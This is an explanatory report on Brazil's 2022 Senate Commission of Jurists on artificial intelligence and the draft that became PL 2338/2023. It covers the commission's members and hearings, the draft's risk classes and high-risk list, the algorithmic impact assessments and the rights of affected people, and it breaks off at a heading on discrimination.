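# Brazil's Senate Commission of Jurists on AI and the origins of PL 2338/2023

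## How the commission was set up and how it worked

The Commission of Jurists on artificial intelligence (CJSUBIA) was a group of 18 legal experts that worked for Brazil's Federal Senate from March to December 2022. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created it to draft a single AI law to replace three bills already before the Senate. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it. Laura Schertel Mendes, a professor of civil law, was its rapporteur, the member responsible for the report. The commission could only advise, so it delivered its draft law of 45 articles in a report of more than 900 pages, and in 2023 Pacheco filed a bill based on that draft as PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or "bill").

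The Senate had asked for a substitute bill (*substitutivo*), a new text that replaces one or more bills already before a chamber. A Brazilian bill must pass both the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate. The chamber where it starts votes first, and the other reviews it. If the reviewing chamber approves the text unchanged, it goes to the president, who signs or vetoes it. If the reviewing chamber amends the text, the first chamber accepts or rejects the changes. A substitute counts as an amendment of the whole text, so the Chamber of Deputies would have had the final vote in Congress on any Senate substitute for a bill that started there.

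### The three earlier bills

Senators Styvenson Valentim and Veneziano Vital do Rêgo wrote two of the bills, PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021 respectively. Both consist mostly of principles, with little detail. Pedro Ramos, a technology lawyer and law professor, reviewed them in 2023 in RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. He thought PL 5051/2019 belonged to the infancy of the debate. He found one part of PL 872/2021 worth building on, a section on the state's own role, including digital education. PL 5051/2019 would have made the "supervisor" of an AI system liable for damage. According to *Brazil's Draft Laws on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 submission from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the bill did not specify whether that meant the developer, the person overseeing the system in use or someone else.

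PL 21/2020 was much further along. Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from Ceará, wrote it, and the Chamber passed it in September 2021 under an urgency procedure, which shortens committee scrutiny. Its ten articles contained a broad definition of an AI system, a list of principles, and guidelines for the state. Public bodies were to make specific rules "only when absolutely necessary", in proportion to the risk of each system, and otherwise encourage self-regulation. Bismarck explained his thinking at the commission's first meeting. He said he had deliberately not tried to foresee everything and wanted Brazil to gain patents, university research and wealth from the technology, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

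Researchers at the Institute for Research on Internet and Society (IRIS) examined the Chamber's text, PL 21/2020, topic by topic for the commission. In *Brazilian Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues pointed out that the bill merely recommended that companies look for bias and reduce it. People could demand information only when they were dealing with a system such as a chatbot, when they wanted to know who operated a system, or when they wanted its general criteria and there was a relevant risk to fundamental rights. The researchers called this a step back from the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018. PL 21/2020 gave people no right of review, whereas Article 20 of the LGPD lets them ask for a review of decisions made solely by automated processing of their data, and for clear information on the criteria used.

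The bill's rule on liability attracted the heaviest criticism. It made fault the main basis for liability, so a victim would normally have to prove that whoever developed or ran the system had done something wrong, and "reasonable efforts" and good market practice could reduce their liability. Under Brazil's Consumer Defence Code of 1990, by contrast, suppliers are liable for harm from defective products and services without proof of fault, and the consumer can generally seek compensation from any firm in the supply chain. Commentators disagree about how the two regimes would have fitted together. Cueva said that the bill took no account of consumer law, whereas Mendes later said that it preserved the Code's rules. Silva and colleagues come closest to reconciling these views, noting that the bill referred to the Code and to the LGPD without stating when each would apply.

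In a speech on 9 June 2022, recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), Cueva gave the fullest explanation of why the Senate did not simply pass the Chamber's text, PL 21/2020. He said the bill took its decentralised model, in which existing agencies each deal with AI in their own field, from the United States, and its attention to risk from the European Union. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021 that banned a few practices, allowed listed high-risk uses subject to duties set in advance, and regulated everything else much more lightly. PL 21/2020 adopted the vocabulary of risk but had no bans and no list of high-risk uses, because its supporters thought later law or self-regulation could keep up with the technology better. Cueva agreed with critics that the bill was too vague to apply to actual cases, and said its fault-based liability ran against the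 trend elsewhere. He said Pacheco had set up the commission because of these uncertainties.

### Mandate and members

Pacheco set up the commission by Act No. 4 of 17 February 2022, which gave the jurists 120 days from their first formal meeting. They held a preparatory meeting on 24 March and opened the commission on 30 March. Mendes's first timetable scheduled the work to end on 12 August, after a pause for the congressional recess. At Cueva's request, Pacheco gave the jurists another 120 days through an act that took effect on 14 July, which moved the deadline to 7 December. The commission approved its report on 1 December and delivered it on 6 December.

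| Member | Field or post | Part in the drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva | Justice, Superior Court of Justice | Chair |
| Laura Schertel Mendes | Civil law and data protection | Rapporteur |
| Clara Iglesias Keller | Technology regulation | Coordinator: concepts, foundations and principles |
| Miriam Wimmer | Data protection; served at the ANPD, the data protection authority | Coordinator: rights and governance rules |
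| Bruno Bioni | Data protection | Coordinator: risk classes and algorithmic impact assessment |
| Mariana Valente | Copyright and internet law | Coordinator: measures to encourage innovation |
| Danilo Doneda | Data protection | Coordinator: supervision and enforcement |
| Ana Frazão | Commercial and competition law | Drafting |
| Claudia Lima Marques | Consumer law | Drafting |
| Fabrício da Mota Alves | Digital law | Drafting |
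| Estela Aranha | Digital law | Drafting |
| Juliano Maranhão | Legal theory, AI and law | Drafting |
| Thiago Sombra | Technology law | Drafting |
| Victor Marcel Pinheiro | Constitutional law; Senate staff | Drafting |
| Frederico Quadros D'Almeida | Senate legislative consultant | Technical notes |
| Filipe Medon | Civil liability for AI | Member of Doneda's subgroup |
| Georges Abboud | Constitutional law | Member |
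| Wederson Advincula Siqueira | Practising lawyer | Member |

"Drafting" marks the seven members, besides the coordinators, whom the commission singled out for helping to write the text. Data protection lawyers coordinated three of the five subgroups, and Ramos later complained that their outlook had too much influence on the result.

Cueva mainly kept the group together, and colleagues credited him with the consensus it reached. Mendes drew up the work plan from members' suggestions, summarized the hearings and merged the subgroups' chapters into one text. She presented it by video from Germany.

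Doneda had helped to write the LGPD, and several members called him a mentor. At the opening meeting he warned them against treating AI as the next step after that law and the Marco Civil, Brazil's internet law of 2014. He said both laws had rested on concepts settled by years of debate, and AI had no comparable foundation. He advised the commission to look for subjects on which effective rules were urgent, possible or plausible, and to keep human beings at the centre. Illness kept him away from the vote on 1 December, and he died before the commission handed over its report on 6 December. His colleagues dedicated the report to him and closed its explanatory statement with his words from March.

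### Hearings and submissions

The work plan had three stages: public participation, foreign experience, and then drafting. Members proposed speakers for twelve panels, which the commission held three a day on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May. The first day covered what to regulate, models of regulation and principles. The second covered the economy and copyright, experience in particular sectors, and levels of risk. The panels on 12 May covered bias, technical reliability and the rights of individuals, and those on 13 May covered liability, supervisory bodies and tools for innovation. Each speaker had 15 minutes before questions. More than 50 took part, among them academics, campaigners, a federal judge, officials, and people from Google, Meta and the banking federation.

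Speakers disagreed mainly about how specific the law should be. According to the commission's final report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), most wanted concrete provisions and not just a declaration of principles. The report quotes twelve who took that view, under a quarter of those who appeared, and four who preferred a general law. João Paulo Cândia Veiga, of the University of São Paulo, advised against haste because most developed countries had no AI law yet. Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes, a specialist in civil liability, was not sure that Brazil needed a bill at all. Andriei Gutierrez, from an association of digital businesses, said Brazil needed one for legal certainty.

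Industry's contributions included proposals for how AI should be regulated. Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, speaking for the technology manufacturers' association P&D Brasil, argued that risk depends on purpose, so a self-driving machine sowing seed on a farm poses a different risk from a self-driving car on a street. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), he asked for liability to be graded in the same way and for penalties to be set in advance. He wanted any central body to coordinate the regulators of each sector. He also wanted authorities to consider each firm's share in a product, since a single application may contain dozens of AI systems from different suppliers and a start-up might otherwise be held liable for a larger partner's faults.

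Mendes presented her conclusions on 18 May. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), she reported broad agreement that Brazil should regulate AI, that the rules should cover both government and business, and that they should differ by use and risk. This slightly overstated the agreement, given Guedes's doubts and the calls for delay. On liability, she said that experts had firmly criticised PL 21/2020 but disagreed on whether AI needed its own regime. She also recalled a European Parliament proposal that Dora Kaufman, a professor in São Paulo, had raised at the hearings. Like the jurists' draft, it set two levels of liability, with liability without fault for high-risk systems and presumed fault, with the burden of proof on the defendant, for the rest.

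Written submissions were open until 10 June, and 102 arrived. They fill about 300 pages of the final report.

### The international seminar

On 9 and 10 June the commission listened to more than 20 foreign specialists. The seven panels, which Cueva listed in Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), were on:

- democracy and fundamental rights
- regulation in other countries
- transparency, bias and due process in automated decisions
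- data protection
- regulatory techniques and the risk-based approach
- markets and particular sectors
- liability

The speakers included the European Commission officials Irina Orssich and Eike Graf, a lawyer from the US Federal Trade Commission, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Christina Montgomery of IBM.

Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a former judge of Germany's Constitutional Court, opened the first panel by arguing against self-regulation. He said that companies such as Facebook and Google had long made the rules of the digital world themselves, and that this period was over. The German court had been moving towards holding very powerful private firms to fundamental rights as well. He questioned a rule, apparently the one in PL 21/2020, that let the state step in only against real risks, arguing that some dangers of learning systems cannot be foreseen. Insurance would not be enough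 to cover them, so he also suggested a compensation fund. He wanted a ban on biometric surveillance of citizens, and he thought the state should cooperate with companies as well as control them. The simultaneous translation was poor, so the details of his argument are hard to recover from the transcript.

In her opening remarks, Mendes said the hearings had shown that inequality and structural racism could make the risks of AI worse in Brazil. The jurists returned to local conditions in the draft's explanatory statement, writing that several seminar speakers had warned against copying foreign law and that the draft was not a "legal transplant". As evidence, they could cite its definitions of direct and indirect discrimination, which come from the Inter-American Convention against Racism. They acknowledged American and European models for impact assessments.

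The Senate's consultants supplied the widest comparison, a study of more than 600 pages on the powers, make-up and working methods of the bodies responsible for AI in 31 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The study includes Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico, but not India, South Africa or other large developing countries outside the OECD. Bioni had said in March that the commission should learn from the global South as well as the North. The comparison with the South depended largely on a few invited speakers at the seminar, including African specialists such as Teki Akuetteh Falconer of the Africa Digital Rights Hub.

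### Drafting and the vote

Five subgroups formed after the hearings, and each wrote chapters of the draft. Some members had joined the commission with plans already in mind. Valente, for instance, had argued in March that Brazil's copyright law left researchers unsure whether they could mine texts and data, while foreigners could freely mine Brazilian material where their own law allowed it. She later coordinated the subgroup on innovation, and article 42 of the draft contains a copyright exception for such mining.

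From June to December the members negotiated mostly in private. Marques said at the handover that they had spoken little in the public meetings and done a great deal in the private ones. The Senate published recordings and transcripts of the hearings, but the negotiations over the text are much harder to follow. Frazão had predicted at the start that members would agree on aims and differ over means. Sombra said at the end that the members were very different people and that the text reflected choices and compromises, but he did not specify which.

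The deciding meeting on 1 December lasted 49 minutes. Mendes went through the draft's three pillars, which are rights for affected people, classes of risk, and governance duties for suppliers and operators. Cueva then invited discussion, but nobody asked to speak. He put the report to a vote by asking those in favour to remain as they were, and it passed unanimously. In Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), Mendes said that there had been no dissent and that the members had not imagined they would manage it. Cueva described the outcome as perhaps an average of their opinions. A unanimous vote of this kind is stronger evidence that the members all found the text acceptable than that they agreed on its harder questions.

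### Criticism of the new start and of the membership

Ramos, who has advised technology companies, thought the draft was technically well made and the most complete of the bills. But he objected that the commission had started from scratch instead of improving PL 21/2020, and that its final report did not explain why. Members had already given reasons. Mendes said in May that every day of hearings had shown the need to go beyond the existing bills, with firmer rights and obligations. In December she called the Chamber's initiative pioneering and said the commission had tried to build on it. Alves, in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), spoke of adding value to an already interesting proposal and perhaps making it more legitimate, because the jurists had listened to so many people.

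The mandate also called for a substitute, which is by definition a new text, and Ramos found that PL 21/2020 covered discrimination thinly and did not address excessive risks. But his criticism of the report has some merit. Cueva told his colleagues on 6 December that the report justified all their choices, yet its explanatory statement lists the three bills without discussing their contents. A deputy could not learn from it what had happened to a particular article of the Chamber's bill.

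His complaint that the industries that use AI took little part is only partly right. The national confederation of industry, the banks, a large hospital and the technology associations all had speakers. Agriculture, oil and gas, and construction, which he also mentions, had no speakers of their own.

Critics objected to the commission's membership while it was still at work. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of 51 digital rights groups and academic bodies, called the commission "welcome" but lacking in diversity in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, an open letter to Pacheco, Cueva and Senator Eduardo Gomes. It also asked for debate across disciplines. All 18 members were jurists, and seven were women. According to Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), civil society groups objected that the commission had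 no Black or Indigenous members and that nobody had considered regional balance or the interests of people affected by AI.

The members answered this criticism by pointing to the hearings. Maranhão had said in March that the subject needed computer scientists, engineers and social scientists, and that the commission would hear them there. In its final report, the commission stressed that speakers came from different regions and had "multiple" racial and gender identities. Ação Educativa accepted that the hearings solved part of the problem. Gaps remained, however. On 29 April the chair announced a researcher from O Panóptico, a project that monitors facial recognition, and a data scientist from PretaLab, a network of Black women in technology, but the minutes list neither as a participant. Late on the last evening for submissions, the commission received *Contribuição ao projeto de Lei 21-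 A de 2020* (2022) from Juristas Negras, a group of Black women jurists.

Speakers at the hearings also had no vote on the text. The clearest example is facial recognition, which several people who spoke or sent submissions wanted to ban in public security. The jurists decided instead to allow it if a federal law set the conditions.

The commission deliberately left out AI's effects on the environment and employment, public-private partnerships, and the steering of investment into AI. After the vote, Maranhão explained that it had followed foreign practice and the academic literature in covering only the relations between suppliers, operators, users and the people AI affects. In March he had asked the commission to look at investment incentives, and its work plan had included research funding and partnerships. In December he said the omitted subjects belonged in Brazil's national AI strategy,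 in public policy and possibly in later laws.

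## Risk classes and the duties attached to them

The jurists' draft regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. It forbids a few uses, allows a longer list of high-risk uses subject to extra duties, and places lighter duties on all other systems. Suppliers classify their own systems, and a public authority can overrule them. The Senado Federal's final report contains the full text.

### Systems, suppliers and operators

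Under article 4, an AI system is a "computational system" that is autonomous to some degree and built to work out ways of reaching set goals. It relies on machine learning, or logic and knowledge representation, or both. It uses data from machines or people to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence a virtual or real environment.

The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reproduces the European Commission's 2021 proposal beside Italy's comments. The proposal also covered statistical methods and systems that generate "content", but it applied only to software. Italy pointed out that some AI functions run purely on hardware. The jurists' term, "computational system", is broad enough to include them.

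A supplier (*fornecedor*) is a person or body, public or private, that develops or commissions an AI system in order to market it, or use it in a service it provides, under its own name or brand, whether or not it charges. An operator (*operador*) uses an AI system in its own name or for its own benefit, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The bill calls both "AI agents", a legal term unrelated to software agents.

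Mendes explained the choice of "operator" in the Senado Federal transcript of 1 December 2022. Some documents call this party the user, but Brazilians understand *usuário* as the consumer or end user. A bank that buys credit-scoring software is therefore an operator, and its loan applicants are affected persons. The term is broader in the EU proposal, where it also covers providers, importers and distributors. The law firm Covington & Burling's English summary, *Brazil's Senate Committee Publishes AI Report and Draft AI Law* (2023), calls the Brazilian operators "users".

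Under the draft's definitions, a firm that only imports or resells a system seems to be neither a supplier nor an operator. In a technical note for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) proposed separate definitions for those who develop, supply and apply a system. They also asked for definitions of "affected" people and "life cycle", terms the draft leaves undefined.

### Preliminary assessment

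Article 13 requires suppliers to carry out a preliminary assessment of every AI system before it reaches the market or enters service, and to record its risk class. Mendes called the task fairly simple, since the supplier only has to check whether the system is on the high-risk list. For a general-purpose system, the supplier must consider the purposes or applications it has indicated. If the supplier concludes that a system is not high-risk, it must keep the documentation so that it can answer for that decision.

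The authority can reclassify a system after giving notice, and can order an algorithmic impact assessment as part of an investigation. If it moves the system into the high-risk class, all the high-risk duties apply. The supplier may also face penalties if its assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue. But article 22 requires suppliers to send their assessments to the authority only for high-risk systems. A private firm that wrongly decides its product is not high-risk might therefore go undetected until someone complains or something goes wrong.

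### Forbidden uses and live biometric identification

Article 14 bans three uses as excessive risks:

- subliminal techniques that are meant to make people act in ways harmful or dangerous to their health or safety, or that have this effect
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of specific groups, such as those linked to age or disability, to make them act in ways harmful to their health or safety
- universal scores with which public authorities rate people's social behaviour or personality, in an illegitimate or disproportionate way, to decide their access to goods, services and public policies

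The bans on subliminal techniques and exploitation also cover behaviour "against the foundations" of the law. Article 2 lists ten foundations, including consumer protection and sustainable development, so a court could extend the bans well beyond health and safety. The ban on social scoring does not apply to private companies, and the words "illegitimate or disproportionate" imply that some state scoring would be lawful. Mendes thought the bans might not change much, because the Consumer Defence Code already prohibits several similar practices.

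Article 15 has a special rule for public security. It covers remote biometric identification that runs continuously in places open to the public, such as cameras that compare passing faces with a watch list. The police could use such a system only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it in connection with an individual criminal case. The purpose would have to be one of the following:

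- prosecuting a crime with a maximum prison sentence of more than two years
- finding victims of crime or missing people
- dealing with a crime in progress

The federal law would also have to require the responsible official to review a match before acting on it. Covington & Burling's summary presents either a law or a court order as sufficient, but the draft requires both.

### The high-risk list

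Article 17 lists 14 high-risk purposes. Mendes said the commission made the list exhaustive so that people could be certain what was high-risk. Most of the entries resemble those in Annex III of the EU proposal.

| High-risk purpose in article 17 | Closest entry in the EU's 2021 list |
|---|---|
| Safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control, water and electricity | Same, plus gas and heating |
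| Education and training, including admission, assessment and monitoring of students | Admission and assessment only |
| Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring of workers | Nearly the same |
| Access to essential private and public services, including welfare | Public benefits and services only |
| Creditworthiness and credit scores | Same, with an exception for small providers' own use |
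| Dispatch of emergency services | Same |
| Administration of justice | Tools that help judges with facts and law |
| Autonomous vehicles that may endanger people | None; separate vehicle laws |
| Health, including diagnosis and medical procedures | None; medical devices covered through product law |
| Biometric identification | Remote identification, live or afterwards |
| Criminal investigation and public security, especially assessments of individuals | Several specific police uses |
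| Analysis of large data sets about crime | Nearly the same |
| Administrative investigations that weigh evidence or predict offences | Similar uses by law enforcement |
| Migration and border control | Four specific uses |

Suppliers cannot add to the list, but the authority can. Under article 18 it may add new uses to the high-risk or the forbidden class if they meet at least one of nine criteria:

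- large scale, judged by the number of people affected, area, duration and frequency
- a possible negative effect on rights, freedoms or the use of a service
- high potential for material, moral or discriminatory harm
- effects on a specific vulnerable group
- harm that is irreversible or hard to reverse
- earlier damage caused by a similar system
- low transparency, explainability and auditability
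- data that make individuals easy to identify, including genetic and biometric data
- people's reasonable expectations about the use of their data, especially confidentiality

Before making a change, the authority must consult any regulator for the sector, hold a public consultation and hearing, and analyse the likely impact. These steps matter because the criteria restrict the authority very little. For example, a film-recommendation service with millions of customers would meet the scale criterion. The same nine criteria apply to both classes, so they don't distinguish uses that deserve a ban from those for which extra duties are enough. Article 18 also mentions only new cases and has no procedure for taking a use off the list.

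### Duties on suppliers and operators

Article 19 applies to every AI system throughout its life. Suppliers and operators must tell people when they are dealing with AI and be open about their governance measures. They must manage data to prevent discriminatory bias, comply with data protection law, and keep information secure. They must also properly separate the data used for training, testing and validation. People affected by a system also have certain rights at every risk level.

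For high-risk systems, article 20 adds the following:

- **Documentation:** how the system works, and the decisions behind its design, introduction and use.
- **Logging:** automatic records that allow checks on accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination.
- **Testing:** tests of reliability suited to the sector and the application.
- **Bias control:** checks for human prejudice in collecting and organising data, for poor coverage of some groups, and for social biases that the system could amplify.
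- **Inclusive teams:** a design and development team put together with diversity in mind.
- **Explainability:** general information about the system's logic and, on request, enough information to interpret a particular result, subject to trade secrets.

Human supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its results, override them and stop the system. They must also know that people tend to trust automated results too readily.

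The commission debated at length whether to write a separate chapter for the state, and settled on a single article, Article 21. It requires public bodies to hold a consultation and hearing before they use a high-risk system, with information on its data, logic and test results. They must record who used the system, for which case and why. Their data must be accurate, representative and tested for bias, and citizens must have easy access to human explanation and review. Public bodies must also publish their preliminary assessments whatever the risk class. If they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks found in an impact assessment, they must stop using the system, a requirement that has no equivalent for private firms in the draft.

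### Algorithmic impact assessment

High-risk systems must undergo an algorithmic impact assessment. Under article 23, one or more professionals with the necessary technical, scientific and legal knowledge must carry it out. They need "functional independence" but may work for the supplier, though the authority can require outsiders to do or audit the assessment.

Article 24 divides the assessment into four steps: preparation, understanding the risks, reducing them, and monitoring. The assessors must record known and foreseeable risks, benefits, the likelihood and severity of harm, the number of people it could affect, the system's logic, and the results of tests. They must also justify any risk that remains after their countermeasures. Where harm could be irreversible, they must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence.

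*Avaliação de Impacto Algorítmico para a proteção dos direitos fundamentais* (Lemos, Buarque and colleagues, 2023) expands these four steps into a practical method with eight. It divides preparation into describing the system, checking that its purpose is lawful, and deciding whether to involve outsiders. Risk analysis is the fourth step. It then divides risk reduction into adopting safeguards, testing proportionality, and reviewing the risks that remain. The last step, documentation and publication, corresponds to monitoring. Lemos, Buarque and colleagues regard their method as consistent with the draft, but it is more demanding, since article 24 does not expressly require the check on lawful purpose or the test of proportionality.

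The conclusions of each assessment must be public, subject to trade secrets. They must cover at least the system's purpose and context, the measures against risk, the remaining risk, and any participation by affected groups. The authority keeps the public documents in an open database under article 43. It also decides how often suppliers and operators must update their assessments. Each update must include some consultation of interested parties, but the first assessment needs their participation only if the authority requires it. This seems backwards, because critics can influence a design more easily before its release.

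### Example: a recruitment tool

Suppose a software company trains a tool on past hiring decisions to rank job applications, and a supermarket chain uses it to choose whom to interview. The company is the supplier, the chain is the operator, and the applicants are affected persons. In its preliminary assessment, the company finds no forbidden use, but screening and filtering candidates is on the high-risk list. The tool is therefore high-risk even if a manager makes the final choice.

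The impact assessment comes next. The draft sets no deadline for it, though doing it before release would make most sense. The assessors might find that past managers favoured applicants from richer districts and that the tool has learned to do the same from postcodes. The company could remove postcodes, correct the training data, and compare how often the tool shortlists people from different groups. It then sends both assessments to the authority, and the conclusions become public. The chain has to keep logs and make sure its recruiters can reject the ranking. If it later discovers an unexpected risk, for example that the tool marks down career breaks and so disadvantages mothers, it must immediately tell the authority and the people affected.

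Article 20 gives suppliers and operators the same duties without dividing them up. A supermarket chain that operates a software company's AI system, for example, cannot document design decisions it did not make, or choose the members of the software company's team. The two firms would have to divide the work by contract, unless the authority issued rules.

A chain that built the tool for its own hiring might not count as a supplier under the Brazilian bill, whereas the EU proposal expressly covers systems developed for "own use". To be a supplier in Brazil, the chain must market the system or use it in a service it provides, and recruiting one's own staff is arguably not such a service. The chain would still be an operator with high-risk duties, but article 13 requires only suppliers to carry out the preliminary assessment.

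### Example: police facial recognition

Under article 15, it would be illegal for police to scan faces live in a metro station without a federal law allowing it. Even with that law, they would need a judge's authorisation and a permitted purpose. They would also have to meet the duties for high-risk systems and for public bodies, including a public hearing and an impact assessment. Before using any biometric system, a public body also needs a legal act that protects people's rights and guards against discrimination.

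These conditions are strict on paper, but a system used to find one suspect has to scan everyone who passes. False alerts are also likely to outnumber correct ones when few of those people are wanted. If 100,000 people pass the cameras, ten of them are wanted, and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will produce about 100 false alerts and at most ten correct ones. Azevedo and colleagues cite police trials in Wales with a similar result: more than nine in ten of nearly 2,500 alerts concerned innocent people. Having an official review each match should prevent some wrongful stops, but the system would still scan everyone else.

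The rule on crimes in progress is unworkable, as Azevedo and colleagues argue, because a judge can hardly authorise a search in advance for a crime that nobody knows about yet. They also call it unconstitutional, because Brazil's constitution allows anyone caught in the act to be arrested without a court order. This goes too far, since article 15 restricts the use of cameras and does not affect the power of arrest.

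Article 21's rules on racial data also conflict. The article forbids public bodies to process such data in biometric systems unless a law expressly allows it, but requires them to test their data for discriminatory bias. Azevedo and colleagues cite 2018 research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial face-analysis systems were more accurate for white men than for Black people and women. A police force could not easily test for racial bias without knowing the race of the people in its sample. The federal law would need an exception for testing.

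The bill protects people much less against searches of recorded footage. Article 15 covers only continuous identification, so police who compare a single image from a recording with a database would probably need neither the special federal law nor a judge's authorisation under that article, though the high-risk duties would still apply.

### How far the draft copied the EU

The high-risk list draws heavily on the EU proposal. Twelve of its 14 entries have a counterpart in Annex III, and the one on crime analysis is nearly a translation. Some entries call individuals *pessoas singulares*, the usual legal term in Portugal, whereas Brazilian lawyers and most of the draft use *pessoas naturais*. The three bans also cover the same subjects as the EU's. Like the draft, the EU proposal generally banned police from using live biometric identification but allowed exceptions, such as searches for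 specific victims, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes proposal for regulating AI*.

European governments had changed their text well before the jurists finished. Council of the European Union (2021) records a compromise that updated the high-risk list and extended the ban on exploiting vulnerability to include vulnerability arising from people's social or economic situation. The jurists gave age and disability only as examples of vulnerability, so their ban could also cover poverty.

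The jurists' claim that their draft was not a "legal transplant" is much more convincing for the duties than for the lists. The EU proposal imposed almost no duties on low-risk systems, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains, whereas the Brazilian draft imposes duties on all of them. For high-risk systems, the EU relied on conformity assessment, a check of technical documents and quality management against set requirements. The jurists chose a study of effects on rights, with published conclusions and some public participation, and added special duties for the state.

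### Objections to the lists

Digital rights groups wanted more bans. In comments on PL 2338/2023, which kept the wording of these articles, Azevedo and colleagues asked for a ban on biometric identification in public security, whether live or from recordings, and on predictive policing, emotion recognition and lethal autonomous weapons. They argued that classifying predictive policing as high-risk would legitimise it, and that biased police records would lead to more surveillance of Black and poor people.

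An advantage of the commission's approach is that it prohibits live facial recognition unless Congress passes a law allowing it. The approach is weaker on predictive policing, which could go ahead without such a law. Even so, one of the proposed bans is too broad, because it would cover all "analytical study" of crimes relating to individuals, which could include ordinary software for tracing payments in a fraud case.

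The critics have a stronger case on emotion recognition. They cite research that found no scientific basis for identifying emotions from facial expressions alone. The draft requires only that people be told about such a system, unless its purpose is on the high-risk list. The EU proposal, by contrast, expressly listed emotion detection by police and border authorities as high-risk. The omission of autonomous weapons is stranger. The EU proposal excluded purely military systems, but the jurists neither excluded them nor put them in a risk class. Azevedo and colleagues also wanted the authority to be able to add new bans, but article 18 already allows this.

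Industry had the opposite concern, that the high-risk list was too broad or too rigid. The wording partly supports this. "Applications in the area of health" could include software that books appointments, and the entry on education could include a spelling tutor. The entry on vehicles is better drafted because it applies only where people could be hurt, which allows for Camargo's distinction between farm machines and cars on a street.

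The dispute continued in the Senate. The Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024) announced a hearing on risk classification, with guests from the software industry, the national confederation of industry and a start-up. An opinion attached to the agenda reports that Brazil's federal audit court had warned against excessive or premature regulation and preferred flexible rules.

A closed list is easier for a small firm to apply than a general test of risk, and the authority may set different requirements for small companies and start-ups. But the draft gives the supplier of a harmless booking tool no procedure for showing that the tool does not belong in the high-risk class.

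## Rights of affected people, civil liability and enforcement

The rights in articles 5 to 12 of the jurists' draft apply regardless of a system's risk class, unlike most of the draft's duties. Mendes called these rights the draft's first pillar because anyone affected by an AI system would have them, according to Senado Federal's *Comissão de Juristas responsável por subsidiar elaboração de substitutivo sobre inteligência artificial* (2022).

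The explanatory statement in Senado Federal's final report describes the individual as the most vulnerable party. AI already affects people every day through recommended content, targeted advertising, credit checks and decisions on public benefits. The first two are not on the high-risk list. If rights had depended on that list, they would also have depended on the supplier's own preliminary assessment, and a supplier's mistake could have deprived people of their rights without their knowledge.

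Under the draft, people can demand an explanation of any result, but they can contest it or ask for human review only if it has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests. The jurists called their aim "informational due process", meaning that people should be able to respond to a decision made wholly or partly by a machine. The draft would apply where a bank clerk signs off on a computer's score, but article 20 of the LGPD might not, because it covers only fully automated decisions.

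| Right | When it applies | What it adds to article 20 of the LGPD |
|---|---|---|
| Prior information (article 7) | Before a person contracts for or uses a system | Notice without a request |
| Explanation (article 8) | On request, for any decision, recommendation or prediction | Partly automated decisions; the data and factors behind the individual result |
| Contestation (article 9) | Relevant legal effects or significant impact | Recommendations and predictions; unreasonable inferences |
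| Human participation and review (articles 10 and 11) | On request for the same effects; automatically where harm may be irreversible or life is at risk | Review by a person, which article 20 does not require |
| Non-discrimination and correction of bias (articles 5 and 12) | Any system that may discriminate | A ban that does not depend on a request for review |
| Privacy and data protection (article 5) | Whenever existing law applies | Nothing new; it refers to existing law |

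### Information and explanation

Article 7 requires that people be told that an interaction or decision is automated, what the system does, and how its use may affect them. They must also be told who operates it, what part humans play, which categories of personal data it uses, and how secure and accurate it is. Developers of systems for vulnerable groups, such as children or older people, must make sure these users can understand the systems and their own rights.

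The timing of the notice suits customers, who can read it before they sign a contract, better than people who never chose to deal with a system. The article requires notice where people are exposed to the system only for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

An explanation under article 8 must cover the system's logic, the main factors behind the specific result, the data and their source, and how much the system contributed to the decision. Where appropriate, it must also give the weight of each criterion in the person's case. It must be free, understandable and provided within 15 days. In complex cases, this deadline can be extended once by 15 days.

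Article 20 of the draft, which requires high-risk systems to be explainable, protects trade secrets, but article 8 has no exception for them. If an applicant cited article 8 to demand the weights in a lender's scoring formula, the lender could cite article 20 to withhold them. The authority or the courts would have to settle the conflict.

### Contestation and human review

Article 9 lets people contest a result and correct incomplete, inaccurate or outdated data. They can also challenge inferences that are discriminatory, unreasonable or contrary to good faith, including those that rely on unsuitable data or unreliable statistical methods, or that take too little account of a person's individual characteristics. The last ground could be very broad, because statistical systems normally assess individuals by traits they share with others.

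Under article 10, the operator can refuse human review only if it proves that such review is impossible. It must then find another effective way to reconsider the decision in light of the person's arguments, and must repair any damage.

Article 11 goes further by requiring people to take a significant part in the process and make the final decision where a decision could endanger life or physical safety, or have effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse. This would suit a hospital deciding on surgery, but it makes little sense for an autonomous car, which may have to brake before anyone can approve the decision. The draft nevertheless allows such cars as high-risk systems. Article 5 says that human participation should take account of context and the state of the technology, so a court could read article 11 more flexibly, although the article itself has no exception.

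### Discrimination

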